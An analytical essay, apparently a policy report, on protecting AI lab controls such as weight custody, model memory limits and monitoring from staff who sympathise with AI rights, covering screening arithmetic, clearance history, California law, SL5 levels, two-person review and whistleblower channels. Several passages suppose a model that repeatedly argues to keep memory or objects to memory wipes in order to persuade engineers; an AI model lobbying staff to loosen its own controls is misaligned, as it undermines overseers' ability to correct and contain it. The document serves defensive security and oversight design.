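(*N* ÷ *B*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ *R*]

| Share of staff who hold the belief | Risk ratio | People excluded per breach prevented | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 520 | 95% |
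| 1% | 50 | 75 | 66% |
| 10% | 2 | 1,375 | 82% |
| 10% | 5 | 700 | 64% |
| 10% | 50 | 295 | 15% |
| 50% | 5 | 1,500 | 17% |
| 50% | 50 | 1,275 | 2% |

Screening staff for a rare belief excludes few people, but it misses most breaches unless the belief greatly raises the risk of one. If the belief is common, screening catches most breaches but removes half the company. The most favourable combination is a fairly rare belief that raises the risk fiftyfold, and no evidence on spies or lab staff suggests an increase anywhere near that large.

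The example also assumes a high rate of breaches. According to Taylor and Snow, fewer than 0.001% of Americans with access to classified information ever commit treason. The example's rate, two people in 5,000, is 40 times that. At a rate of 0.001%, the lab would have to exclude 28,000 believers, more than five times its entire staff, to prevent one breach. But treason is a much bigger step than widening a model's permissions, so the true rate of breaches at labs may well be higher than the rate of treason.

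Screening could still be justified despite a high cost per breach prevented, because a breach could be enormously expensive. Suppose that losing a skilled employee costs the lab $1 million. Excluding the 500 believers then pays if a serious breach would cost more than $700 million. *AI Security Priorities* puts the possible commercial value of model weights in the billions, so on these numbers alone, screening could be worthwhile.

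The same reasoning would also justify dismissing everyone else. A non-believer's risk is 1 in 3,500, so once a breach costs more than $3.5 billion, the expected loss from keeping a non-believer exceeds the $1 million cost of dismissal. Dismissing all staff would be absurd, but the reasoning does support restricting access. Most employees can do their jobs without being able to copy the weights, and removing that ability costs far less than $1 million a head. It also reduces the risk from non-believers, who commit most of the breaches in this example, and doesn't require asking staff about their beliefs.

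### The federal loyalty programme

The United States tried screening for belief in March 1947, when President Truman ordered a loyalty check on all civilian federal employees and job applicants. The FBI searched its files for each name and investigated further if it found anything suspicious. Loyalty boards then heard the doubtful cases and could consider, among other things, membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any organisation that the attorney general had listed as subversive.

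By the middle of 1952, officials had checked more than four million people under President Truman's loyalty programme and charged about 9,000. Loyalty boards dismissed or turned away 378 people, fewer than one in 10,000 of those checked. In 1950 Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate committee that the programme had not uncovered any espionage. Historians estimate that about 2,700 people lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned between 1947 and 1956, but that period also includes the broader programme that President Eisenhower introduced to replace Truman's.

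Meanwhile, the authorities found spies by other means. Decoded Soviet messages led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom it arrested with her Soviet contact in 1949. That same year, the Loyalty Review Board cleared William Remington, a Commerce Department economist. A jury later convicted him of lying when he denied giving secret information to a Soviet courier.

Defenders of the programme could reply that it frightened spies away or stopped them from applying. The boards also had fewer active spies to find by 1947, because Soviet intelligence had cut off many of its American sources after the courier Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI in 1945. The count of zero therefore doesn't prove that Communist belief was irrelevant to spying, and several of the wartime spies were in fact Communists. It does show that a programme can screen millions of people and find no spies,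 even when the belief it looks for is connected with spying.

### Robert Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's case shows what can happen when officials judge a person's beliefs, associations and advice together. He had many Communist friends and relatives before the war, and the army knew this when it cleared him to run Los Alamos. In 1943 he gave security officers a false account of how a friend had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviets. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the weapons programme after the war, reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance.

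In 1949 Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. The following spring, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June 1954 the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority said they based their decision on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb.

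Oppenheimer's false account was a legitimate concern because it was conduct rather than belief, and it affected an investigation. But officials had known about it for years while he held some of the most sensitive posts in the country. They held it against him only after the politics around him had changed and he had opposed a weapon that powerful people wanted. The hearing was also unfair because the FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence against him. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision because of its flawed process.

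A strict ban on people with Communist ties would have kept out Fuchs, whom British officials let in despite reports of his politics. It would also have kept out Oppenheimer, who isn't known to have given away any secrets.

### What American clearance rules weigh

Modern clearance rules give less weight to opinion. Federal agencies use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4, to decide who may see classified information. The guidelines cover 13 subjects, of which three concern loyalty and the rest include debt, drugs, crime and the misuse of computers.

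According to ClearanceJobs, Guideline A (allegiance) covers unlawful speech or action meant to harm or overthrow the government, or to stop others from exercising their constitutional rights. This includes supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage or terrorism against the United States. Guideline B (foreign influence) covers relatives, property and business interests that a foreign power could use to pressure someone. Guideline C (foreign preference) covers acts that suggest a person puts another country first. Henderson (2019) notes that the 2017 revision added a clause to Guideline A about "placing the welfare or interests of another country above those of the United States", and argues that it belongs under Guideline C.

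SEAD-4 states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Officials therefore look for acts and ties that count against a person, rather than asking applicants to prove they hold the right views. By this standard, the DIA was right not to revoke Ana Montes's clearance merely because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua.

The line between opinion and conduct isn't perfectly clear. *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information*, an older version of the SEAD-4 guidelines, lists as a concern "association or sympathy" with people who commit or attempt sabotage, espionage and similar acts, and SEAD-4 keeps the phrase. Sympathy is a state of mind, but here it means sympathy with people who commit serious crimes, which is much narrower than agreeing with their politics. An applicant can also answer the concern, for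 example by showing that the involvement was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest.

A company could borrow that distinction and treat an engineer who urged colleagues to smuggle out a model's weights as a concern, but not one who argues in public that AI systems deserve rights. In 2016 ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, released a review of the research behind these guidelines. The review is organised around a psychological theory called planned behaviour, in which an attitude leads to an act only through an intention to act. That intention also depends on what other people would approve of and on whether the person thinks they could do it. A lab that asks only about attitudes would miss these other influences and the intention itself.

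SEAD-4 binds government agencies but not private companies. The Department of Energy, for example, had to adopt it (Federal Register, 2017). A private lab can copy its guidelines, but employment law restricts how the lab may use them.

### What employers in California may ask

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restricts only the government, not private employers. Most states also give private employees little protection for their politics, but California, where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters, gives them more.

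California's Labor Code forbids employers to control or direct their employees' political activities, or to threaten dismissal to make them adopt or abandon a course of political action. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that this protection covers people who promote a cause as well as those who support a party or candidate. An employee who campaigns for AI rights, open weights or a pause in development could probably rely on it. It is less clear whether it protects an employee who only holds such a view in private, and no court is known to have ruled on beliefs about AI.

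California also forbids discrimination based on religious creed, which can include beliefs that play a similar part in someone's life to a traditional religion. In 2002 a state appeals court decided that a job applicant's veganism didn't qualify, because it was a secular philosophy that didn't address ultimate questions about life and death. A belief in AI moral status based on philosophical argument probably wouldn't qualify either, for the same reason. Blake Lemoine, who said he had judged LaMDA to be a person in his capacity as a priest, might have had a stronger claim. So might a successionist who thinks humanity's purpose in the universe is to create its replacement. Few managers would want to decide whether an employee's views about AI were religious, but they would have to do so before taking action over them.

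One lawsuit came close to the situation a lab would face. Around 1990, the retailer Target gave applicants for security guard jobs a psychological test that included questions about religion and sexual orientation. An appeals court sided with the applicants in 1991, because the state constitution protects privacy and Target hadn't shown that the questions were relevant enough to the job. The parties settled before the state's supreme court could decide the case, so the ruling isn't a binding precedent. A lab could argue that beliefs about AI are far more relevant to guarding a model than religion is to guarding a shop, but it would need evidence, and no study has yet measured the connection.

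Other laws limit how labs can screen staff. Federal law stops most private employers from using polygraph tests, which *AI Security Priorities* lists among the possible parts of a government clearance investigation. The paper also suggests examining social media behaviour, but California limits when employers can ask staff for access to their personal accounts.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports that a company buys from an outside investigator. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. In *Stealth Stealing*, his testimony to the US Senate, Lyons (2026) argued that these rules effectively prevent companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because the candidate shouldn't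 see a counterintelligence assessment. Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies resist economic espionage, asked Congress to override the state law.

This concern has some merit, since a real foreign agent could learn from the report what investigators had missed. But the copy also lets an innocent person correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name, and Oppenheimer's hearing shows why that matters. The act doesn't require advance notice when an employer already suspects the person of misconduct, so it mainly obstructs secret checks on people who have given no cause for suspicion. A secret check on someone's beliefs would usually fall into that category.

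### The government's offer to help with vetting

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI and national security. It gives the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises. The memorandum gives no criteria for vetting and doesn't mention beliefs.

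The deadline passed in early October. No vetting partnership is publicly known, though agencies and companies could have set one up without announcing it. David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, was still asking the government to provide vetting support to frontier labs when he testified to a House committee after the memorandum (*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). He wanted security to focus on privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties.

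A dispute over nationality did follow quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that export controls weren't in the memorandum, yet they dominated much of the debate within weeks.

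Congress has concentrated on foreign ties too. In April, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they vet and monitor staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals they employ, and which roles they close to Chinese nationals (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators didn't ask about anyone's views on AI.

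Screening by nationality would also exclude many people for each breach prevented. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If members of a group that large were five times as likely as everyone else to commit a breach, the lab in the invented example above would have to exclude 1,900 people per breach prevented, and would lose most of its researchers.

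Just Security instead proposes matching vetting to access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about regular travel, continuing contacts and business ties abroad. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face a review based on SEAD-4 that continues after they start. It would consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities* names ideology as one reason an insider might become a threat, but it too leaves beliefs about AI off its list of what to examine. It also warns that heavy vetting can slow research and put off talented people.

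Just Security also suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources and avoid some of the difficulty with ICRAA, but an employee couldn't answer an accusation that even the employer hadn't seen. Federal workers who went before the loyalty boards had a similar problem, because they often couldn't find out who had informed on them.

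If officials began asking about ideology, constitutional limits on government could also apply. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), a case against a shipyard machinist, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of Communist organisations from working at any defence plant. The court accepted that Congress could keep spies and saboteurs out of sensitive jobs, but objected that the law covered all members, regardless of their beliefs, their conduct or how sensitive their job was.

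### Asking in only a few posts

*Robel* leaves open asking more of people in the most sensitive jobs, and the best case for asking about belief applies only to those jobs. Suppose a lab needs 20 people with access to its model weights and has 200 suitable candidates, 20 of whom hold the belief. With the risks from the original example, choosing only non-believers would cut the expected number of breaches over ten years by about 29%, from 0.008 to 0.0057. Even this small reduction would be worth about $23 million if a theft of the weights cost $10 billion. The lab would still have 180 candidates to choose from, and the 20 it passed over would keep their jobs.

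Employers already ask about beliefs for some jobs. A board would be careless to hire a head of safety without finding out whether they want humans to stay in control, since an executive can lawfully lift a restriction. Asking could also help employees, since someone who thinks wiping a model's memory is cruel might be relieved not to have to do it.

This argument holds up arithmetically, but it assumes that people tell the truth. Suppose the lab sends all 5,000 staff a questionnaire. Half of the 500 believers admit the belief, and the questionnaire wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so the lab excludes 475 people. But the believers who would commit a breach are more guarded, and only one in ten of them admits the belief. Excluding the 475 then prevents about 0.14 of a breach, while excluding 475 people at random would prevent 0.19. The questionnaire does worse than random selection because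 it excludes people who answer honestly and misses most of those who would commit a breach.

Beliefs can also change, so a lab would have to keep asking, and staff would learn which answer lets them keep their posts, making their answers unreliable. The psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed federal employees in the early 1950s and found people becoming careful about what they read, which groups they joined and what they discussed. A lab employee who had become similarly cautious might not tell security staff that a stranger from an AI-rights charity had asked for an internal document, and the lab would lose a useful warning.

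The people who lose their jobs may also be the ones a lab most needs, because someone who takes machine consciousness seriously may also think hard about AI's dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lab has 250 safety researchers and 100 of them are among the 500 believers. Excluding believers would remove 10% of the staff but 40% of the safety team. The remaining staff would be less likely to object when an executive wanted to skip a test.

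Managers would also choose which beliefs to ask about. They would be unlikely to screen out people who think AI will bring enormous benefits, since they probably think so themselves, but that belief also gives someone a reason to cut a safety review short. Oppenheimer's opponents had real evidence against him, including Communist friends and a lie he had told, but removing him also got rid of a man whose caution was inconvenient to them. Managers at a lab could just as easily use a belief test against staff who disagree with them about the speed of development.

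For the few posts where the stakes justify asking something, a lab would do better to ask about the job than about beliefs. An interviewer could explain that the work includes wiping a model's memory every evening, even if the model objects, then ask whether the candidate could do that and whom they would tell if they came to think it wrong. A candidate can lie about this too. But an honest answer shows whether the candidate is willing to do the work, which a believer might accept and a non-believer might refuse, and the lab has no need to record anyone's philosophy. The lab has to ask again every year or so, and people will answer candidly only if they can step down from the post without losing pay or standing.

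## Protecting controls when staff disagree about them

A lab that doesn't screen staff for their beliefs has to assume that some of the people who run its controls would like to see a control removed. It can still make the controls hard for any of those people to weaken. The lab can first list the actions that would weaken a control, then reduce the number of people who can take them, require two people for each action, log the reasons, and review the decisions afterwards. These steps also protect against bribery, haste and mistakes, so a lab can start on them before anyone has settled how dangerous a particular belief is.

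### Listing the actions and cutting access

A list of sensitive systems would miss some of the actions that matter. It would include the memory setting of the internal model that isn't allowed to keep notes between sessions. But an engineer could get the same result by giving the model a shared folder that is kept between sessions, and might do this for convenience without thinking about safeguards. The list should therefore describe effects, such as "the model can read something it wrote in an earlier session", as well as settings. A lab can test the list by asking a few engineers to find ways around it.

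The list should also include managers' decisions, such as releasing a model before testing ends or granting a team a permanent exception, so that the lab's rules cover research directors as well as engineers.

Limiting access also means limiting how long it lasts. The few people who need to change a model's permissions or copy its weights usually need to do so for one task. If their access expires when the task ends, fewer people have it on any given day. It also helps to split up powers, because if the person who can widen a model's permissions can't mute the alarm that reports the change, somebody else will notice.

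Some limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights of the most sensitive models in isolated enclaves whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to carry a model away. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. The delay would apply equally to a thief and to an engineer who believes the model deserves to be free. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media, so the lab would still need rules about who may handle them.

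### Five levels of access in the draft SL5 standard

SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels in a scheme devised by RAND. It means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. No lab has to follow their draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse it.

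The draft assigns every position a sensitivity level according to what the person can reach.

| Level | Vetting | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Accepting dual authorisation; giving notice of travel |
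| 5 (custodians of the weights) | As for level 4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The lab would repeat the vetting every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if someone changes role or monitoring raises a concern. Repeating it makes sense if, as Martin and Mercer report, most known insiders become threats after joining. Outside developers would also have levels, which would help with cases like the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.

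At the top level, Thiergart and colleagues add two rules that involve a second person. Two-person integrity requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in areas where staff can reach protected information, and only people at level 5 may enter without an escort. Dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands, and one of them must be a level 5 custodian if the command involves the weights. Each lab decides which other commands need dual authorisation, so a lab could guard its weights well and still let one engineer switch on a model's memory if it hadn't required dual authorisation for that command.

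Thiergart and colleagues propose a vetting scheme but call private-sector vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough without government help. In a later working draft, the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, describes two possible paths. In one, government investigators and officials do the vetting through a formal partnership. In the other, labs could run the five-level framework themselves, although it would work much better if governments shared information.

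Martin and Mercer think many established practices in the wider field have only a limited basis in evidence. This gives a lab more reason to rely on the parts of the standard that still work when vetting fails, such as slow connections and second approvals. Few labs are likely to have all of these soon. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier labs doesn't reach SL5, and labs will probably automate AI research before it does.

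### Labs' promises about insiders

In May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, covered many kinds of attacker but excluded sophisticated insiders. This group included employees with lasting access to systems that process model weights. The standard also excluded insiders working for a state. When Anthropic began applying the standard that month, it said its controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, would reduce most insider risk.

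Under the exclusion, Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that it could stop those employees, though it may still have guarded its weights against them. The excluded group would include a believer with daily access to the weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses general measures such as giving people only the access they need, and lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework expresses its security goals as RAND levels, so its commitment on protection from insiders depends on the level it sets for a given model. The third level is the first at which RAND expects a system to stop insiders. Labs revise these documents often, so anyone assessing a lab should ask for the current version and for which employees could defeat the lab's controls if they wanted to.

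The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to name insiders among the threats they protect against, and to run background checks on people who could read or alter the parameters of unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, but Meta refused. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

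### Why the choice of reviewers matters

The two-person rule is weakest when both people find the same argument convincing. Suppose 20% of staff hold a belief and would wrongly approve a request that matches it 25% of the time, and nobody else would. One randomly chosen reviewer would approve 5% of such requests (0.20 × 0.25), while two randomly chosen reviewers would both approve 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05).

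But if both reviewers hold the belief, they approve 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). That is 25 times as many as a random pair and slightly more than one random reviewer, so the lab would be less safe than with one random reviewer, despite doing twice the work.

| Who has to approve | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|
| One random reviewer | 5% |
| Two random reviewers | 0.25% |
| Two believers | 6.25% |
| The requester and one random reviewer | 5% |
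| The requester and one believer | 25% |
| Two people from a team in which 50% hold the belief | 1.56% |
| One person from that team and one from a team in which 5% hold it | 0.16% |

A lab can get most of the benefit without asking anyone's opinion, by drawing the reviewers from separate teams. People with similar convictions probably cluster in certain teams, because they choose similar work and talk to each other, so separating the reviewers should make a like-minded pair less likely. In the last two rows of the table, separating them cuts wrong approvals tenfold.

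The requester shouldn't choose the reviewers or count as one of them. Many companies already require a second engineer to check every software change, but the change's author counts as the first, which gives the 5% and 25% in the table. Ideally, software picks both reviewers from a rota after the request comes in. The official US security guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on also suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. With a rota, neither a model nor an outside campaigner could predict whom to persuade.

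This calculation holds only if the reviewers decide independently. If the second of two believers approves 75% of the time instead of 25% after seeing that a respected colleague has approved, the chance that both approve triples from 6.25% to 18.75%. Each reviewer should therefore record a decision before seeing the other's.

A refusal should also affect later attempts at the same request. If an engineer could submit a request to ten different pairs of believers, the chance of at least one approval would be about 48%. With random pairs, it would still be 2.5%. The approval system should show reviewers every earlier version of a request, and an engineer who resubmits one should have to explain what has changed.

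Choosing reviewers from separate teams helps much less when nearly everyone shares the belief. If 90% of staff believe that delay costs lives, and a quarter of those believers would approve a bad request for that reason, two randomly chosen reviewers would both approve it about 5.1% of the time, compared with about 6.3% for two believers. The lab then needs a reviewer in a different position, such as someone outside the company or someone whose pay doesn't depend on releases. It can also set written conditions before any request arrives, for example that a model may not have memory until the monitoring team can read everything stored in it.

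### Logs that somebody else keeps

For each action on the list, the log should record what changed, who asked, who approved, the reason they gave, and when the change expires. The people who can make these changes shouldn't be able to edit the log. Nathan Laatsch's case suggests that this rule should cover the security team too.

An unapproved change should trigger an immediate alert, because a theft of weights may be over within hours. For approved changes, a monthly review of a random sample is probably enough. The reviewer would check whether the stated reason was true, whether the change went further than the approval, and whether any temporary permission ended.

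Urgent cases need a separate rule, since waiting for a second approver can be dangerous. One person should be able to pause a model or tighten a restriction alone, with a review the next day. A frightened employee could misuse this power to halt a training run that has nothing wrong with it, but a needless pause usually just costs money and is easy to reverse. One person should be able to loosen a restriction without a second approver only in a real emergency, such as when a system that monitors other models has to be restored.

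Labs could also learn from each other's logs. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the sharing of information and incidents second in importance among its proposals. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security services to labs, which is a reason for caution about its recommendations. But sharing incidents would cost little compared with most of them.

### Handling the engineer's request

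If an engineer formally asks the lab to let the internal model keep notes between sessions, the request form should include a question about whether the argument came from the engineer's own work, a colleague, someone outside the company, or the model. The lab shouldn't count the answer against the request. An engineer who writes "the model has raised this about twenty times since March" has given the lab important information, and engineers will stop disclosing such things if the first one to do so is questioned by security.

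If the argument came from the model, the lab should treat it as a report to examine. Staff who don't work with the model every day can check whether it objects to memory wipes when nobody has mentioned them, whether it also objects to changes that should be harmless, and whether it will argue the opposite just as fluently. These checks can show whether the model's statements depend on what the user says, as LaMDA's seem to have depended on Blake Lemoine's questions, but they can't settle whether the model suffers.

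The reviewers should get a short summary written by a person, with the model's own words attached for reference. The summary should be short because AI's advantage over expert debaters probably came largely from how much information it could deliver. Neither the model nor another copy of it should draft the request, summarise it or help the reviewers assess it.

Two people from other teams then decide separately. They should hear from the monitoring team, whose work the change would affect, and consider the argument on its merits. If memory would speed up drug research, the reviewers should estimate how much research time refusing would lose. They should also look for a way to meet the concern without loosening the control. For example, if the objection is to destroying the notes, the lab could save them in an archive that staff can read and the model can't.

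Waiting about a week before a requested change takes effect gives others time to object and the engineer time to withdraw a request made after a bad day. A week is probably too short for the effect of a persuasive conversation to wear off, and waiting makes little sense for changes that are trivial or easy to reverse.

Finally, the reviewers explain their decision in writing to everyone who works with the model. An approval should expire after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless somebody makes the case again. If the reviewers refuse, they should state what evidence would change their decision and who can hear an appeal. The same steps should apply to the research director, because a clever model or lobbyist would try to persuade a director who could skip them. Any request for an override should go to a board member or a committee that doesn't report to the director.

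### Giving dissent a lawful route

Some staff will still disagree after a fair refusal, and the lab should want them to keep objecting through channels it can see. A poor response by the organisation is one step on the critical path, though most people whose employers ignore them only complain or leave. Many of the spies in Project Slammer believed that breaking a rule was their only option. An employee who has somewhere to take an objection will find that harder to believe.

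Good records also prevent disputes about whether staff raised concerns and whether anyone answered them. Edward Snowden said he had raised his worries with colleagues and supervisors before he leaked. The National Security Agency said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question. Dated records of complaints and the answers to them would have shown who was right.

Companies have sometimes discouraged staff from objecting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality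 agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

Several labs now have internal channels for safety concerns. In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who thinks the policy itself is wrong, or that a model is suffering under it, may not have a breach to report.

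Concerns about model welfare therefore need a separate channel, run by someone who knows the subject and can recommend changes. Some of these changes could be inexpensive. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so an engineer there can no longer justify copying such a model as the only way to save it from deletion.

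The person who runs the channel for staff concerns should judge each concern on its evidence, not on how many people repeat it. If thirty engineers forward the same plea after talking to copies of one model, the lab should treat their messages as one report. The channel should also be separate from the security team. The person running it might pass on a message in which someone plans to break a rule, but not the names of people who are only worried about a model.

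Whistleblower laws give employees a route outside the company, but they have large gaps. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

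The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 separately protects employees who report that a developer has broken it, and California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. An engineer who thinks lifting the memory restriction would be reckless, but neither illegal nor catastrophic, may have no protection under either law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues note that New York, unlike most states, protects people who report dangers as well as breaches of the law.

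The U.S. Congress had not passed wider protection by mid-October 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to a committee in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill.

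In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in October that the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The separate whistleblower bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

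A bipartisan draft federal bill would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on SB 53's employee protections would depend on the final wording.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of worker, covering contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive only protects reports of breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks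 and secure those models, so many safety failures would count. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but would probably struggle to rely on European law if fired in California.

The directive also protects people who report properly from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. That protection would cover an employee who passes a regulator a memo received at work, but not one who breaks into a server to copy weights.

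None of these laws seems to protect someone who reports only that a model is suffering, because that concern involves no danger to the public and, so far, no breach of the law. Until that changes, the lab's own reporting channel is the only formal route for staff who believe this. If the lab closes it, they have to choose between silence, resignation and breaking the rules.

### Slower work, more surveillance and less candour

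If a lab handles 40 requests a week and two reviewers spend half an hour on each, the reviews take 40 hours, or one person's working week. A frontier lab can easily afford that, but delay and mistaken refusals may be a bigger problem. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of good requests by mistake, a pair blocks 19% of them, and engineers who often lose good requests will look for ways around the system. The two-reviewer rule should cover only actions that could do serious harm, with standing approval for routine ones.

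*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, describes five levels of security that become more burdensome as they get stricter. The first two add little burden. The third introduces formal insider-threat programmes and probably still suits an ordinary company. The fourth and fifth may include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and could change how the whole organisation works.

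Compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know everything, protects secrets but makes review harder, because a reviewer from another team may know too little about the model to spot a bad argument. It also stops an engineer who has had a troubling conversation with a model from talking it over with a friend at work. A lab could deal with part of this by clearing a small group of reviewers to see several compartments. Those reviewers would know a great deal, so they shouldn't also be able to change anything.

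Monitoring people is harder to justify than monitoring actions. Software that read messages and flagged 1% of a lab's 5,000 staff each month would produce 6,000 alerts in ten years. At the earlier invented rate of two serious breaches in that time, the lab would investigate 3,000 alerts for each breach, even if the software caught both. Alerts for widening a permission without approval would be much rarer and would always identify something worth asking about, and nobody would have to read what engineers write about consciousness.

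Even a log of reasons can make people less candid. Engineers may learn to write "deadline" on every form because it sounds more respectable than pity for a model. The lab can reduce this by showing people how it has used the log and by never using an honest answer against the person who gave it. These steps won't eliminate the problem, so a log full of deadlines may not show that sympathy played no part.

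### Telling whether it works

A lab can test the two-person rule with drills, submitting realistic requests that reviewers ought to refuse. If reviewers refuse all 60 requests in a year's drills, the true rate of wrong approvals is probably below about 5%. That is good evidence that the lab isn't picking pairs who both hold the belief in the example, since such pairs would pass all 60 drills only about 2% of the time. Confirming the 0.25% rate expected of random pairs would take about 1,200 drills. The drills should include several kinds of argument, such as that a customer is impatient, a patient is dying, or a model says it is afraid.

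Ordinary records can also show whether the controls are working. Reviewers who approve everything within a minute aren't checking what they approve. If they never disagree with each other, they may be conferring first, or one may be deferring to the other. If people use emergency powers every week, those powers have become the normal process. The lab should also track how often senior staff override a refusal and whether the same few people keep asking for overrides.

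The simplest measure of how a lab handles staff concerns is how long people wait for a proper answer. EU whistleblowing rules allow seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. These are reasonable outer limits, though an engineer who thinks a model is currently in distress needs an acknowledgement sooner. Some concerns should also lead to changes, because if a lab has received 80 concerns about model welfare and acted on none, staff will conclude that the channel is only there to collect complaints.

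If staff raise fewer concerns, they may be content or they may have given up. Anonymous surveys can help tell which, and the European code of practice suggests using them to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The share of reports that are signed is another clue. If most reports were signed last year and nearly all are anonymous now, the lab should find out what happened to the people who signed.
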